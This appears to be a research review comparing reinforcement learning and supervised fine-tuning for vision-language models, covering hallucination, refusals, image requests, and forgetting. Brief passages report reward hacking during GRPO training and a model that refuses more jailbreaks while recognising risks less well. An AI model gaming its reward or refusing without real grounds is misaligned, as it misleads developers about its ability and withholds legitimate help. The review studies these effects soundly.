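Annotators in both projects counted errors rather than choosing the answer they preferred. LLaVA-RLHF and MM-RLHF did use human preferences for training, but the scores that showed improvement came from model judges. Arena votes would measure the effect of RL on human preference only if developers entered both the SFT checkpoint and its RL version. Until recently, many developers had only one of the two. The March 2025 survey by Yu and colleagues noted that leading VLMs had rarely gone through thorough preference training after SFT.

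### Fewer errors or fewer claims?

A model can avoid hallucination by describing less of the picture. To check for this, researchers can measure coverage, the share of objects in the image that the model mentions. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, report it at each stage of OPA-DPO, which fine-tunes the model on GPT-4V's corrections before running DPO. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on AMBER:

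| Training | Answers with a hallucination | Mentioned objects that are absent | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 7.7% | 51.6% |
| SFT on corrections | 23.2% | 5.6% | 52.8% |
| SFT on corrections, then DPO | 11.6% | 2.2% | 47.9% |
| DPO without the SFT step | 22.6% | 3.8% | 48.0% |

SFT reduced hallucination by a third while coverage rose slightly. DPO then halved the remaining rate but lowered coverage by about five points. Yang and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off and describe the resulting model as slightly conservative.

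If coverage tracks the number of true mentions, DPO removed about two-thirds of the false mentions and a tenth of the true ones. Mentioning fewer objects at random would have left the share of mentioned objects that are absent at 5.6%. The trade-off was even better in the same paper's retest of RLAIF-V, where the rate of answers with a hallucination fell from 34.7% to 16.2% and coverage fell only from 51.6% to 50.4%. Yu, Zhang and colleagues had filtered their pairs so that preferred and rejected answers differed in length by less than a word on average, which removes one obvious reason for the model to learn to give shorter answers.

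Stopping early could still explain part of the drop, because errors tend to come later in a description. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites evidence that VLMs rely more on their own text and less on the image as a caption grows. In *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* (2026), two VLMs tested before any further training hallucinated more in long captions than in short ones. A model that leaves out its last few sentences would therefore lose more false mentions than true ones, even if it interpreted the image no more accurately.

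Comparing answers of different lengths can show whether a model hallucinates less only because its answers are shorter. *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (2025) trained LLaVA-NeXT on preferences that the model generated by checking its own answers. At 80% of the maximum length, the trained model hallucinated less often than the original did at 40%, with similar coverage, so shorter answers can't explain the reduction.

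Shorter captions sometimes explain much of the reduction in hallucination. *When Prompts Override Vision* (2026) compares three ways of building preference pairs for Qwen2-VL-7B. In one of them, the preferred descriptions were about half as long as the rejected ones, and DPO shortened the model's captions by more than 70%. In an example from the paper, the resulting caption has no hallucinations but leaves out much of the scene. The other two methods produced captions closer to the original length that also avoided the hallucinations.

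The same thing can happen when a model learns from rewards on its own captions. In *BalCapRL* (2026), RL without length control made captions shorter than the original model's and lowered their score on DCScore, a measure of detailed captioning. Setting a minimum length prevented this, but setting a maximum didn't. Allowing longer captions generally improved DCScore but lowered scores on CapArena, which compares captions in pairs.

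Earlier research on text models found that a reward based only on length could reproduce most of the gain from RL with human feedback. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* notes that nobody has run a clean version of this experiment on VLMs. Doing so would help settle how much of LLaVA-RLHF's higher judge score came from length, and how much of later models' lower hallucination came from brevity.

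### Smaller gains on a stronger model

Most of the large reductions above come from LLaVA-1.5 and other models from 2023 and 2024. In *Instruction-Oriented Preference Alignment for Enhancing Multi-Modal Comprehension Capability of MLLMs*, Wang, Liao and colleagues (2025) trained a stronger model, Qwen2-VL-7B, on several preference datasets with the same DPO settings. The preferred answers in their own dataset, IPA, are those that follow the instruction and agree with a reference answer.

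| Preference data | MMHal-Bench (out of 6) | HallusionBench (hallucination) | MM-Vet (open-ended questions) | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | 50.0 | 63.1 | 76.6 |
| RLHF-V | 3.5 | 50.2 | 60.4 | 76.6 |
| RLAIF-V | 3.4 | 50.2 | 58.2 | 78.8 |
| IPA | 3.7 | 54.3 | 64.2 | 84.0 |

Training Qwen2-VL on the RLHF-V and RLAIF-V data barely changed either hallucination score and lowered its MM-Vet score by three to five points. This tests the datasets more than the methods behind them, because the published RLAIF-V pairs contain other models' mistakes, which Qwen2-VL may rarely make, instead of fresh answers from Qwen2-VL.

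IPA did better than LLaVA-RLHF, but it also improved LLaVA-Bench more than MMHal-Bench. On the newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it raised LLaVA-Bench from 75.2 to 87.3 and MMHal-Bench from 3.7 to 3.9. IPA revises answers to include more supporting detail, which LLaVA-Bench's judge also rewards.

The full IPA dataset made the weaker LLaVA-1.5-7B worse. Wang and colleagues suspect that its 336×336-pixel image encoder could not capture the details described in the preferred answers. Removing answers longer than 150 words fixed the problem. If this explanation is right, preference pairs can teach a model to guess, as SFT examples can, by rewarding true statements about details its encoder misses.

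### Expressing uncertainty and refusing

In theory, RL should teach a model to express doubt when it can't see enough to answer. The evidence from LLaVA-RLHF is only anecdotal. Sun and colleagues showed a parked motorcycle with no rider and asked for the rider's gender. The SFT model answered that the rider was a man. After RL, the model gave the better answer that the image did not provide enough information, but it went on to discuss what gender the rider might be. In the airport example, the RL model was more specific than the SFT model, naming an airport instead of only the city.

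Caution is easier to measure with yes/no questions. In POPE, the model is asked whether a given object is in a picture, and the right answer is "yes" half the time. After OPA-DPO, LLaVA-1.5-7B was right in 95.6% of the cases where it answered "yes", up from 89.1%, but its overall accuracy fell from 84.9% to 82.6%. These figures imply that it recognised about 68% of the objects that were present, down from 80%. Nearly all of this change had already happened after the SFT step, so the added caution here came mostly from SFT rather than DPO.

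After training on MM-RLHF, in which about 7% of the data were safety questions, LLaVA-OneVision-7B refused many more jailbreaks, which are requests designed to get round a model's safety training. It refused 88.3% of one set of jailbreaks that combined text and images, up from 62.0%, and 95.8% of those with instructions written inside an image, up from 79.5%. But its score for identifying risks fell from 82% to 76%, so the model became more willing to refuse without getting better at recognising danger. Tests with harmless questions would be needed to show whether it also began refusing those.

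### Asking for a sharper image

A model that can't read a sign can ask for a better picture instead of guessing or expressing doubt. In *VisionThink*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to teach Qwen2.5-VL-7B when to do this. The model first receives a reduced image that uses a quarter of the usual visual tokens, and it can either answer or request the original. The team skipped preliminary SFT because it lowered accuracy on general questions, and used a prompt to get the first requests.

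The vision-language model receives 1 point for a right answer, as judged by a language model that compares it with a reference, and 0.5 for correct formatting. With only these rewards, the vision-language model learned to request the original image every time, since sharper images usually help. When the team subtracted 0.1 from right answers that used the original, the model stopped requesting it at all, because it could sometimes guess correctly from the blurred version.

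The solution was to make the penalty depend on the question. Among the sampled answers, let $C_{\text{low}}$ be the number that are right using only the small image and $C_{\text{high}}$ the number that are right after a request. The share of right answers that didn't need the original is

$$s = \frac{C_{\text{low}}}{C_{\text{low}} + C_{\text{high}}}$$

Answering directly carries a 0.1 penalty if $s$ is below 0.2; otherwise, requesting the original does. If one answer is right from the small image and nine are right after a request, $s = 0.1$, so the lucky guess receives 1.4 points and each of the other nine receives 1.5. GRPO compares answers within a group, so even this small difference pushes the model towards requesting the original.

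After training, VisionThink requested the full-resolution image far more often for charts and text-heavy images than for general questions. Across nine benchmarks, it averaged 101.4% of the base model's full-resolution scores while using about half the visual tokens. The base model averaged 92.1% when it received only small images. On ChartQA, which requires reading charts, the base model's accuracy fell from 79.8% to 62.9% with small images, while VisionThink scored 79.8%. VisionThink used more tokens than usual on ChartQA because it often had to process both the small and full-resolution images.

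To separate the effect of RL from the effect of letting the model ask for the full image, Yang and colleagues also trained a version that always received it. This version scored 67.5% on MM-Vet and VisionThink scored 67.1%, both well above the base model's 61.6%, so the improvement came from rewarding correct answers rather than from asking. On MathVista, the full-image version scored 71.2%, but VisionThink scored 67.5%, slightly below the base model's 68.2%, so on some tasks saving tokens cancelled out the gain from RL.

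## What does reinforcement learning add to a model that has already been fine-tuned?

In the most closely controlled study so far, RL added about 1.5 to 5 percentage points to the accuracy of VLMs already trained with SFT. Two other studies found that SFT followed by RL produced a worse model than RL alone. The difference in results seems to depend mainly on who wrote the reasoning in the SFT examples and how far that reasoning differs from the way the model already answers.

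### Four models, one pool of questions

Yu and colleagues made the controlled comparison in *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (December 2025). They drew the SFT and RL training sets from the same 13 collections of questions about geometry problems, charts, science diagrams and similar images. The SFT set had about 50,000 examples with worked reasoning, which the team generated with Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B, discarding wrong answers. The RL set had about 30,000 questions. During RL, the model sampled ten answers to each question, which the team checked with a rule.

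The scores are average accuracies on four benchmarks of mathematics with images: MathVista, MathVision, MathVerse and We-Math.

| Model | Before | SFT | GRPO | SFT, then GRPO | DAPO | SFT, then DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 30.3 | 33.0 | 31.4 | 34.7 | 31.0 | 38.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 39.1 | 47.7 | 45.7 | 50.2 | 47.0 | 50.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 41.5 | 49.6 | 47.8 | 51.2 | 49.7 | 51.3 |
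| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.9 | 53.6 | 54.2 | 55.2 | 56.0 | 55.9 |

GRPO added 1.6 to 2.5 points to the SFT models, and DAPO added 1.7 to 5.0. Without SFT, GRPO added more than five points to each of the three stronger models, so SFT had already produced much of the gain that RL would have brought. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, SFT alone added 4.7 points and GRPO alone added 5.3. If the two methods had taught separate skills, using both should have added about 10 points, but it added only 6.3. Nearly all of GRPO's gain over that SFT model came from MathVerse and We-Math, while scores on MathVista and MathVision rose by less than a point each.

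Yu and colleagues focus more on the reverse question of how much SFT adds to RL. With DAPO, SFT added 7.0 points to the 2-billion-parameter model, 3.6 to Qwen2-VL-7B, 1.6 to Qwen2.5-VL-3B and nothing to Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The 2-billion-parameter model hardly improved with RL alone. After SFT, DAPO raised its score from 33.0% to 38.0%, the largest gain from RL among the SFT models.

### How the SFT model sets RL's starting point and speed

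Yu and colleagues explain the smallest model's results by saying that, without SFT, it gave too few right answers for RL to reinforce. Its average benchmark score of 30.3% doesn't quite establish this, because if it had a 30% chance on every question, ten samples would include both right and wrong answers 97% of the time. The explanation holds only if the model nearly always failed on many questions, or if it did worse in training than on the benchmarks. It may well have done worse in training, because RL also required a set format, whereas for the untrained models' benchmark scores, a separate language model extracted the answer from whatever they wrote.

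A simplified calculation shows how the starting point affects speed. Suppose a question has one right and one wrong answer, and let $p$ be the probability of the right one. With large groups of samples, GRPO raises the log-odds $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ at an average rate of $\eta\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ per update, where $\eta$ is the step size. Starting from $p_0$, the number of updates needed to reach $p = 0.5$ is

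$$T = \frac{2}{\eta}\left(\sqrt{\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}} - \sqrt{\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}}\right)$$

This gives $19.7/\eta$ updates from a 1% chance, $8.3/\eta$ from 5% and $3/\eta$ from 20%. If SFT raises the chance from 5% to 20%, RL needs about a third as many updates. With small groups, the advantage of SFT is larger, because at 5% only 40% of groups of ten contain a right answer. The formula leaves out clipping, the KL penalty and the effect of one question on another. It also assumes that SFT changes only $p$.

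### Worked solutions and bare questions

Yu and colleagues found that SFT on 2,000 examples reached about the same accuracy as GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, on 20,000 questions. SFT was more accurate than GRPO with 1,000 to 5,000 examples. From 10,000 to 20,000 examples, GRPO kept improving while SFT levelled off or got slightly worse, most clearly on Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

Each SFT example needs a full solution, while RL needs only the final answer, so SFT's low data requirement helps most when a good teacher is available to write the solutions. The levelling off may also be partly due to the training schedule. The team made six passes through the 10,000 examples but only three through the 20,000, so both runs had the same number of updates.

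These results support using SFT on a few thousand good solutions, then RL on a larger set of questions that have answers but no solutions.

### Effects on other tasks

Training on mathematics did not reliably help with other questions about images. Yu and colleagues tested the models on five benchmarks of everyday perception and general knowledge, such as RealWorldQA, a set of questions about real scenes. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average score fell from 69.3% before training to between 65.8% and 67.5%, depending on the method. On Qwen2-VL-7B, every method raised the average slightly. SFT tended to do better on open-ended questions, and RL on multiple-choice and yes/no questions.

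On text-only benchmarks, SFT improved on the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B, while GRPO without SFT did slightly worse than SFT. GRPO after SFT matched or improved on SFT alone, so RL preserved SFT's gain on text even though all the RL training questions involved images. Whether RL generally forgets less than SFT is a separate question that depends partly on the SFT data.

### Rising reward and falling accuracy

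More RL does not always improve a model. When Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO, the training reward kept rising, but accuracy on MathVerse and We-Math rose, levelled off and then fell. On We-Math, this happened with both 5,000 and 10,000 training questions.

They describe this as reward hacking. Ordinary overfitting would produce the same curves, since a model that repeatedly sees the same few thousand questions can learn their answers without getting better at mathematics. In either case, developers need held-out questions to decide when to stop training, because training reward is a poor guide.

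Models trained with SFT and then GRPO generally had higher test accuracy than models trained with GRPO alone, even though they ended with lower training rewards. Choosing between them by training reward would therefore usually have meant picking the less accurate model.

### When imitated reasoning holds RL back

An earlier study reached almost the opposite conclusion about SFT. In *SFT or RL?*, Chen, Tu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2-VL-7B with GRPO and raised its average on six mathematics benchmarks from 28.8% to 32.5%. When they ran SFT on 25,000 examples before GRPO, the average was only 19.8%.

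Their SFT examples came from a chain of models. GPT-4o described each image, and DeepSeek-R1, which cannot take images, reasoned from the description to an answer. GPT-3.5 then removed references to the description, so the reasoning read as if it were based on the image itself. Finally, another GPT model discarded examples with wrong answers.

SFT on these examples lowered scores even without RL. Qwen2.5-VL-3B's average fell from 31.8% to 21.6% with 25,000 examples and to 12.7% with 126,000. Using fewer SFT examples before GRPO did not solve the problem, since even with 5,000, the 3B model scored well below one trained with GRPO alone.

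In the training curves, a higher starting reward did not lead to a higher final reward. SFT on 10,000 examples let RL start with an average reward of about 0.20 instead of 0.05. By the end, the SFT model had reached about 0.35, while the model without this extra SFT had reached about 0.5. SFT seems to have changed more than the starting chance of a right answer, because otherwise the SFT model should have stayed ahead.

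Chen, Tu and colleagues suggest that SFT taught the model to imitate the look of reasoning, including hesitation and apparent self-correction, and that this limited what it tried during RL. They call the imitated self-corrections "pseudo aha moments". Their results give only weak evidence that these phrases were to blame. Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 21.3% after SFT on 55,000 examples that contained them, almost the same as after SFT on 25,000 examples without them, so something else about the examples seems to have caused most of the harm.

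### Long reasoning before RL

In *The Synergy Dilemma of Long-CoT SFT and RL*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied examples with a long chain of thought (CoT), reasoning that the model writes out before its answer. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with SFT, GRPO and five combinations of the two, using the same 34,000 questions each time. The scores are averages over five benchmarks, mostly of mathematics and university-level questions with images.

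| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 50.3 |
| SFT | 51.4 |
| RL | 55.1 |
| SFT, then RL | 51.4 |
| SFT and RL interleaved | 53.6 |
| Worked solutions gradually withdrawn during RL | 54.9 |
| SFT on a mixture of both kinds of answer | 54.0 |
| Averaging the weights of the SFT and RL models | 54.3 |

RL added nothing to the average of the SFT model. Cutting SFT to a single pass through the data didn't help either.

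SFT and RL changed the model in different ways. The researchers sorted questions by how often the original model answered them correctly in 16 attempts. RL improved accuracy at every difficulty level. SFT lowered accuracy on the easiest questions but raised it on the hardest, sometimes by more than RL did. SFT also made answers more than ten times as long on average. In its MathVision answers, the SFT model used the word "wait" 249,091 times, while the original and RL models never used it.

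Such long answers cause problems for RL. When answers were limited to 4,000 tokens, about a fifth of the SFT model's answers soon hit the limit, and training became unstable and crashed. The team had to raise the limit to 16,000.

For questions the model never got right, the most successful combination gave it a worked solution to imitate. Over time, the model was given only the beginning of the solution to complete, and eventually no help at all. This method scored 54.9% and RL alone scored 55.1%, so it is hard to tell which is better. None of the combinations clearly beat RL alone.

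The settings of the RL stage mattered about as much as the choice of combination. Removing the KL penalty lowered the RL-only score from 55.1% to 52.9%, and removing the easiest questions lowered it to 52.8%. Questions the model always answers correctly still affect training through the KL penalty, which discourages the model from changing those answers. Yu and colleagues, however, started from the same model and found that DAPO, which drops both the penalty and the easy questions, beat GRPO by 1.8 points.

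### Same models, opposite results

Weak models seem to need SFT more. In *SFT or RL?*, Qwen2-VL-2B scored 20.5% before training and 20.3% after GRPO alone, which agrees with Yu and colleagues' result for the same model. The published version's abstract also acknowledges that SFT can help models that struggle to follow reasoning instructions, though it recommends using very little.

But model strength can't explain the whole disagreement, because SFT before RL had opposite effects on models of the same name and size:

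| Study | Model | Who wrote the SFT reasoning | RL alone | SFT, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Qwen2-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 32B | 45.7 | 50.2 |
| Chen, Tu and colleagues | Qwen2-VL-7B | DeepSeek-R1, from descriptions of images | 32.5 | 19.8 |
| Yu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 32B | 54.2 | 55.2 |
| Chen, Yu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, retrained to reason like DeepSeek-R1 | 55.1 | 51.4 |

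The studies use different sets of benchmarks, so only scores in the same row are comparable. All of these RL runs used GRPO.

The most obvious difference is the teacher. Yu and colleagues used VLMs from the same family as the models they trained, so the solutions were probably close to what the trained models might have generated themselves. DeepSeek-R1 reasoned from text that could include details the trained model's image encoder would miss. Imitating such reasoning can train a VLM to produce details it can't detect in the image, just as SFT on airport photographs can train it to guess a city.

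The way the examples were selected may have made this worse. To get their smaller SFT sets, Chen, Tu and colleagues ranked all 126,000 examples by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a model, and kept the most improbable ones. They hoped that harder examples would teach more, but this method chose the examples least like the model's own writing. The selection can't be the only cause, because the full set did even more damage to Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

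Yu and colleagues tested the effect of the data by comparing their SFT set with the one from *The Synergy Dilemma*. The *Synergy Dilemma* set caused larger drops on three general image benchmarks. Its solutions also came from a Qwen VLM, but one that had learned to write in DeepSeek-R1's much longer style, so style seems to matter as well as the teacher's model family. At test time, removing the instruction to reason made little difference, which suggests that the training data caused the drops.

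That comparison covers only SFT. To settle the disagreement, researchers would need to keep the model, questions and RL stage fixed and change only the teacher.

The developer's earlier fine-tuning also complicates the comparison. Both Chen studies started mainly from Qwen models already tuned to follow instructions, so RL "alone" means RL without additional SFT. Chen, Tu and colleagues also tested a version of Qwen2-VL-7B without instruction tuning. Adding SFT before GRPO lowered its score by 5.0 points, from 30.7% to 25.7%, compared with a 12.7-point drop for the instruction-tuned version. Some of the harm from new SFT may therefore come from overwriting useful behavior the model had already learned.

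### SFT without images

If SFT mainly prepares a model to reason, its examples may not need images. Chen, Yu and colleagues found that SFT on 1,000 text-only problems, with solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average on image benchmarks from 50.3% to 52.5%. SFT on 34,000 questions with images raised it only to 51.4%. Solution quality mattered, since SFT on the same 1,000 problems with solutions from a Gemini model lowered the average to 48.7%.

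In a side experiment, Microsoft's *Mage-VL* tests what happens when RL with images follows text-only SFT, an idea taken from the model Kimi K2.5. The released Mage-VL model had no RL stage. The researchers trained one VLM with ordinary SFT on images and another with SFT on text-only mathematics and code, using about the same number of tokens, and then trained both with RL on questions with images.

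| Benchmarks | Text-only SFT | Text-only SFT, then RL | Image SFT, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions about images | 61.3 | 64.4 | 63.7 |
| Reasoning | 31.6 | 41.3 | 33.4 |
| Reading text and charts | 55.4 | 59.4 | 49.9 |
| All 24 benchmarks | 48.4 | 54.3 | 49.0 |

RL raised the text-only SFT model's score by almost six points, and its reasoning score by nearly ten. That model reached its best result after 2,175 RL updates, compared with 4,415 for the model with image SFT.

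The team argues that SFT on images makes a VLM forget some of its ability to reason in text, which then limits RL. But the SFT datasets differed in subject as well as format. The text data covered mathematics and code, while the image data covered general questions about images, so it isn't surprising that the model trained on text reasoned better. The paper also gives no score for the image SFT model before RL, so we can't tell whether RL improved that model less or whether it started from a lower score.

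The text-only SFT model did better overall, but about a fifth of its advantage comes from one benchmark on describing scientific charts, where it led by 27 points. It did worse on RealWorldQA, where its score fell from 59.1% to 55.7% during RL, while the model with image SFT finished at 62.7%.

### RL without images

Apertus 1.5, a family of open models from Swiss public institutions, was trained in the reverse order, with images in SFT and only text in RL. Unlike most VLMs, which pass an encoder's output through a projector, Apertus turns an image into tokens from a fixed vocabulary.

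In *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one 8-billion-parameter model on text and another on a mixture of text, images and audio. The SFT examples for both included written-out reasoning. The researchers then gave each model 200 updates of text-only GRPO, with separate runs for mathematics, general reasoning and instruction following.

Text-only RL widened the multimodal model's lead over the text model on mathematics. Both models improved by about the same amount on general reasoning, so the multimodal model stayed ahead, and the two converged on instruction following. These were all text benchmarks, and the researchers did not test image questions after these runs. Each curve also comes from a single run. The multimodal model had trained on 27.5 billion tokens during SFT, compared with 10.2 billion for the text model, so its lead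 may not have come from the images and audio.

Xu and colleagues also found that written-out reasoning in SFT improved the model's scores on image benchmarks when the model reasoned before answering, but lowered them by 2.2 points when it had to answer directly.

For the released models, the RL stage mixed text with some image tasks. Its effect is easiest to measure on instruction following, where a rule can check requirements such as the length of an answer. These are text-only results for the 8-billion-parameter model:

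| Training after SFT | IFEval | Multi-IF |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.2 | 74.0 |
| DPO on a fixed set of pairs | 80.0 | 77.2 |
| DPO on new answers from the model | 86.1 | 81.4 |
| RL with verifiable rewards | 85.8 | 83.0 |
| RL, then DPO on new answers | 89.6 | 84.5 |

RL added 5.6 and 9.0 points to the SFT model, more than GRPO added to any of Yu and colleagues' SFT models on mathematics. DPO gave similar gains when it trained on fresh answers from the model, but much smaller gains or none when it trained on a fixed set of answers. This fits the earlier evidence that training on the model's current answers matters more than whether the algorithm is called RL.

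### How much more a longer RL stage could add

The RL stages in all these studies are short by the standards of large developers. Yu and colleagues' main GRPO runs made two passes through about 30,000 questions with ten answers per question, or roughly 600,000 answers in total. The RL run for the 8-billion-parameter Apertus model used about a million answers, and Xu and colleagues report that the model's scores had not levelled off by the end.

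The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the company Reflection, describes a far larger run. Beam is a model for coding, reasoning and using software tools, so its results are evidence about language models, not VLMs. Its RL stage lasted four weeks on about 10,500 processors and generated more than 100 million answers. Performance kept improving as the team used more computing power for RL, and it showed no sign of levelling off. If VLMs behave similarly, RL could add more to an SFT model than the few points gained in the smaller studies. Gains that large would probably require many more training questions, since test accuracy fell when Yu and colleagues kept training on a few thousand.

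## Does reinforcement learning generalise better and forget less than more fine-tuning?

At the settings researchers commonly use, RL generalises better than further SFT, meaning that what the model learns works better under conditions that differ from training. RL also causes less forgetting, meaning that training on one task does less harm to the model's performance on others. Much of the difference disappears when SFT uses a lower learning rate, which makes each change to the weights smaller, or trains on answers the model might have written itself. In Yu and colleagues' tests on everyday images, neither method was consistently better, but other studies report large gaps.

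### A card game and a navigation task

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on two tasks and then changed the rules or the images.

In the card game, the model receives four playing cards and must write a formula that uses each card's number once and equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 during training. In the rule test, they count as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt includes the new values. In the visual test, the rule stays the same, but the model trains on black suits and is tested on red ones.

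In the navigation task, the model follows written directions through street-view photographs. It trains with compass directions such as "northeast", and the rule test replaces these with directions such as "left" and "slightly right". For the visual test, it trains on routes in New York and is then tested on 18 routes in nine cities. Both tasks also have text-only versions.

Chu and colleagues began with a round of SFT. Without it, RL on the text card game failed completely, because the original model gave long, unstructured answers that could not earn useful rewards. They then trained one copy of the SFT checkpoint with more SFT and another with PPO, using equal computation. A rule-based checker gave feedback after each wrong answer, and the model could try again.

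| Test | Shared starting point | More SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new values | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards as images, new values | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Cards as images, new colour | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| Navigation from text, new directions | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation from images, new directions | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Navigation from images, new cities | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

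The card scores are percentages of games solved, and the scores for new directions are percentages of individual steps taken correctly. The new-city scores correspond to 3, 2 and 14 of the 18 routes.

RL did better than further fine-tuning in every comparison, but some of the differences were small. With new card values, it gained only three or four points. With images and new directions, neither method completed more than 1% of whole routes, since one wrong step makes the whole route fail.

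SFT also did worse than RL on card images under the training rule. Chu and colleagues tried ten more SFT runs, varying the learning rate and which parts of the model were frozen, and none kept improving beyond 30%. SFT's poor scores on that task under new conditions therefore partly reflect a failure to learn the game.

The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% on text directions is more striking. Every SFT example used compass directions, so the model could fit the data without reading the list of allowed moves. It probably kept answering in compass directions even when the list changed. If so, the fall reflects a failure to follow instructions more than a loss of spatial skill. RL training never varied the list either, yet the RL model could still use the new one.

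Much of RL's gain also depended on retries. In the text card game, RL with one attempt per problem raised success under the new rule by only 0.5 points, while RL with ten attempts raised it by 6.0 points with the same amount of computation. The main SFT examples contained only correct first answers, but adding examples with mistakes and feedback didn't help SFT, so practice at revising can't fully explain RL's gain.

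The experiment shows that more SFT on uniform examples can destroy a model's ability to follow a changed instruction, and that RL from the same checkpoint need not. It doesn't show that SFT memorises by nature, because it covers one model and two narrow tasks, and the extra learning rates were tested only on card images, with results reported under the training rule. When Chu and colleagues started RL from a heavily overtrained SFT checkpoint, it could not restore performance under the new rule.

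### Forgetting over a series of tasks

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on seven sets of image questions in turn, including science diagrams, photographs taken by blind people and pathology slides. They measured forgetting as the drop from the model's best accuracy on each task to its final accuracy. The drop averaged 10.4 points with SFT and 2.3 with GRPO. On ScienceQA, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 76.1% with SFT and from 95.6% to 93.0% with GRPO. On MMMU, which was not used in training, SFT lowered the score from 52.1% to 40.1%, while GRPO raised it to 54.2%.

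However, SFT's learning rate was ten times GRPO's. GRPO also learned one of the tasks much less well, reaching 41.3% on the pathology questions against 62.2% for SFT, and a model that changes less is likely to forget less. Not every RL algorithm prevented forgetting, either. On MMLU-Pro, a text-only exam, the score rose from 47.5% to 48.3% with GRPO but fell to 35.4% with ReMax, which compares each sampled answer with the model's most predictable one.

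The tasks may also have been too easy to retain. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that these datasets came out two to seven years before the model, so its pretraining data may have included similar material. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B on five newer datasets, one after another, including navigation puzzles and financial charts.

| Training | Average accuracy just after learning each task | Average accuracy at the end | Average on 11 other tests |
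|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 59.5 |
| SFT | 62.8 | 40.3 | 44.9 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 59.3 | 48.5 | 53.1 |
| GSPO, a later relative of GRPO | 70.1 | 55.9 | 50.9 |

Between learning the tasks and the end of training, SFT lost 22 points, GRPO lost 11 and GSPO lost 14. RL still forgot less than SFT, but its losses were several times those in the earlier study, and it also damaged general abilities.

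### How much depends on the learning rate

*On-Policy Adaptation Mitigates Hyperparameter-Sensitive Forgetting in Vision-Language Models* tests the effect of learning rate directly by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small labelled photographs, with a range of learning rates and training lengths. GRPO caused little forgetting at any setting, while SFT's forgetting depended strongly on the setting. High learning rates in SFT gave better accuracy on the training task but catastrophic losses on other tasks. A developer who picks SFT's learning rate by accuracy on the new task alone will therefore tend to pick one that causes forgetting. Recognising everyday objects is a familiar task for a VLM, so GRPO's small losses here don't contradict its larger ones on Luo and colleagues' tasks.

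*Fine-tuning VLMs Without Forgetting Is Easier Than You Think* reports that using a low learning rate or training fewer weights is enough to prevent forgetting when a VLM processes unfamiliar images.

The strongest challenge to the claim that RL forgets less than SFT comes from work on text models. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, had found that RL forgets less while learning the new task as well or better. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, re-examined the case where SFT had forgotten most, Llama-3.1-8B trained on a general-knowledge exam. With a lower learning rate and smaller batches, SFT matched GRPO's gain and lost essentially nothing on other tasks. In a second experiment, on using software tools, making SFT gentler lowered the score on the new task by 1.0 point but preserved 9.3 more points on the old ones.

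SFT and RL losses produce updates of different sizes, so using the same learning rate for both wouldn't make a comparison fair. It is better to tune each method for both learning and retention, as Joshi and colleagues did for SFT. Lai and colleagues' main comparison instead used one fixed learning rate for each method.

### Training on the model's own answers

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better*, tested whether RL forgets less because of its algorithm or because the model writes its own training answers. They cut photographs into nine shuffled pieces and trained Qwen2.5-VL to work out the original order, which the untrained model never managed. One SFT run used bare answers, and another used reasoning written by GPT-4o. A third used correct answers that the model itself had produced during a GRPO run. These are the results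 for the 7-billion-parameter model:

| Training | Puzzles solved | RefCOCO (locating objects) | POPE (hallucination) | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 90.0 | 86.2 | 51.3 |
| GRPO | 75 | 89.4 | 86.0 | 50.0 |
| SFT on bare answers | 80 | 32.9 | 16.3 | 22.4 |
| SFT on GPT-4o's reasoning | 78 | 52.5 | 74.1 | 46.1 |
| SFT on answers from the GRPO run | 81 | 81.4 | 83.1 | 48.8 |

With the same algorithm and default learning rate, SFT lost 8.6 points on RefCOCO when it trained on answers collected from GRPO, compared with 37.5 when it trained on reasoning from another source. GRPO lost only 0.6, though its learning rate was a tenth of SFT's, which may account for some of the remaining gap. On this test, SFT can therefore get most of GRPO's protection against forgetting from its training data, but someone still has to run GRPO first to collect the answers.

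The model trained on bare answers scored 0% on MMStar, a multiple-choice test, which is well below chance. It had probably started answering every question in the puzzle's format, so the damage may be less permanent than it looks.

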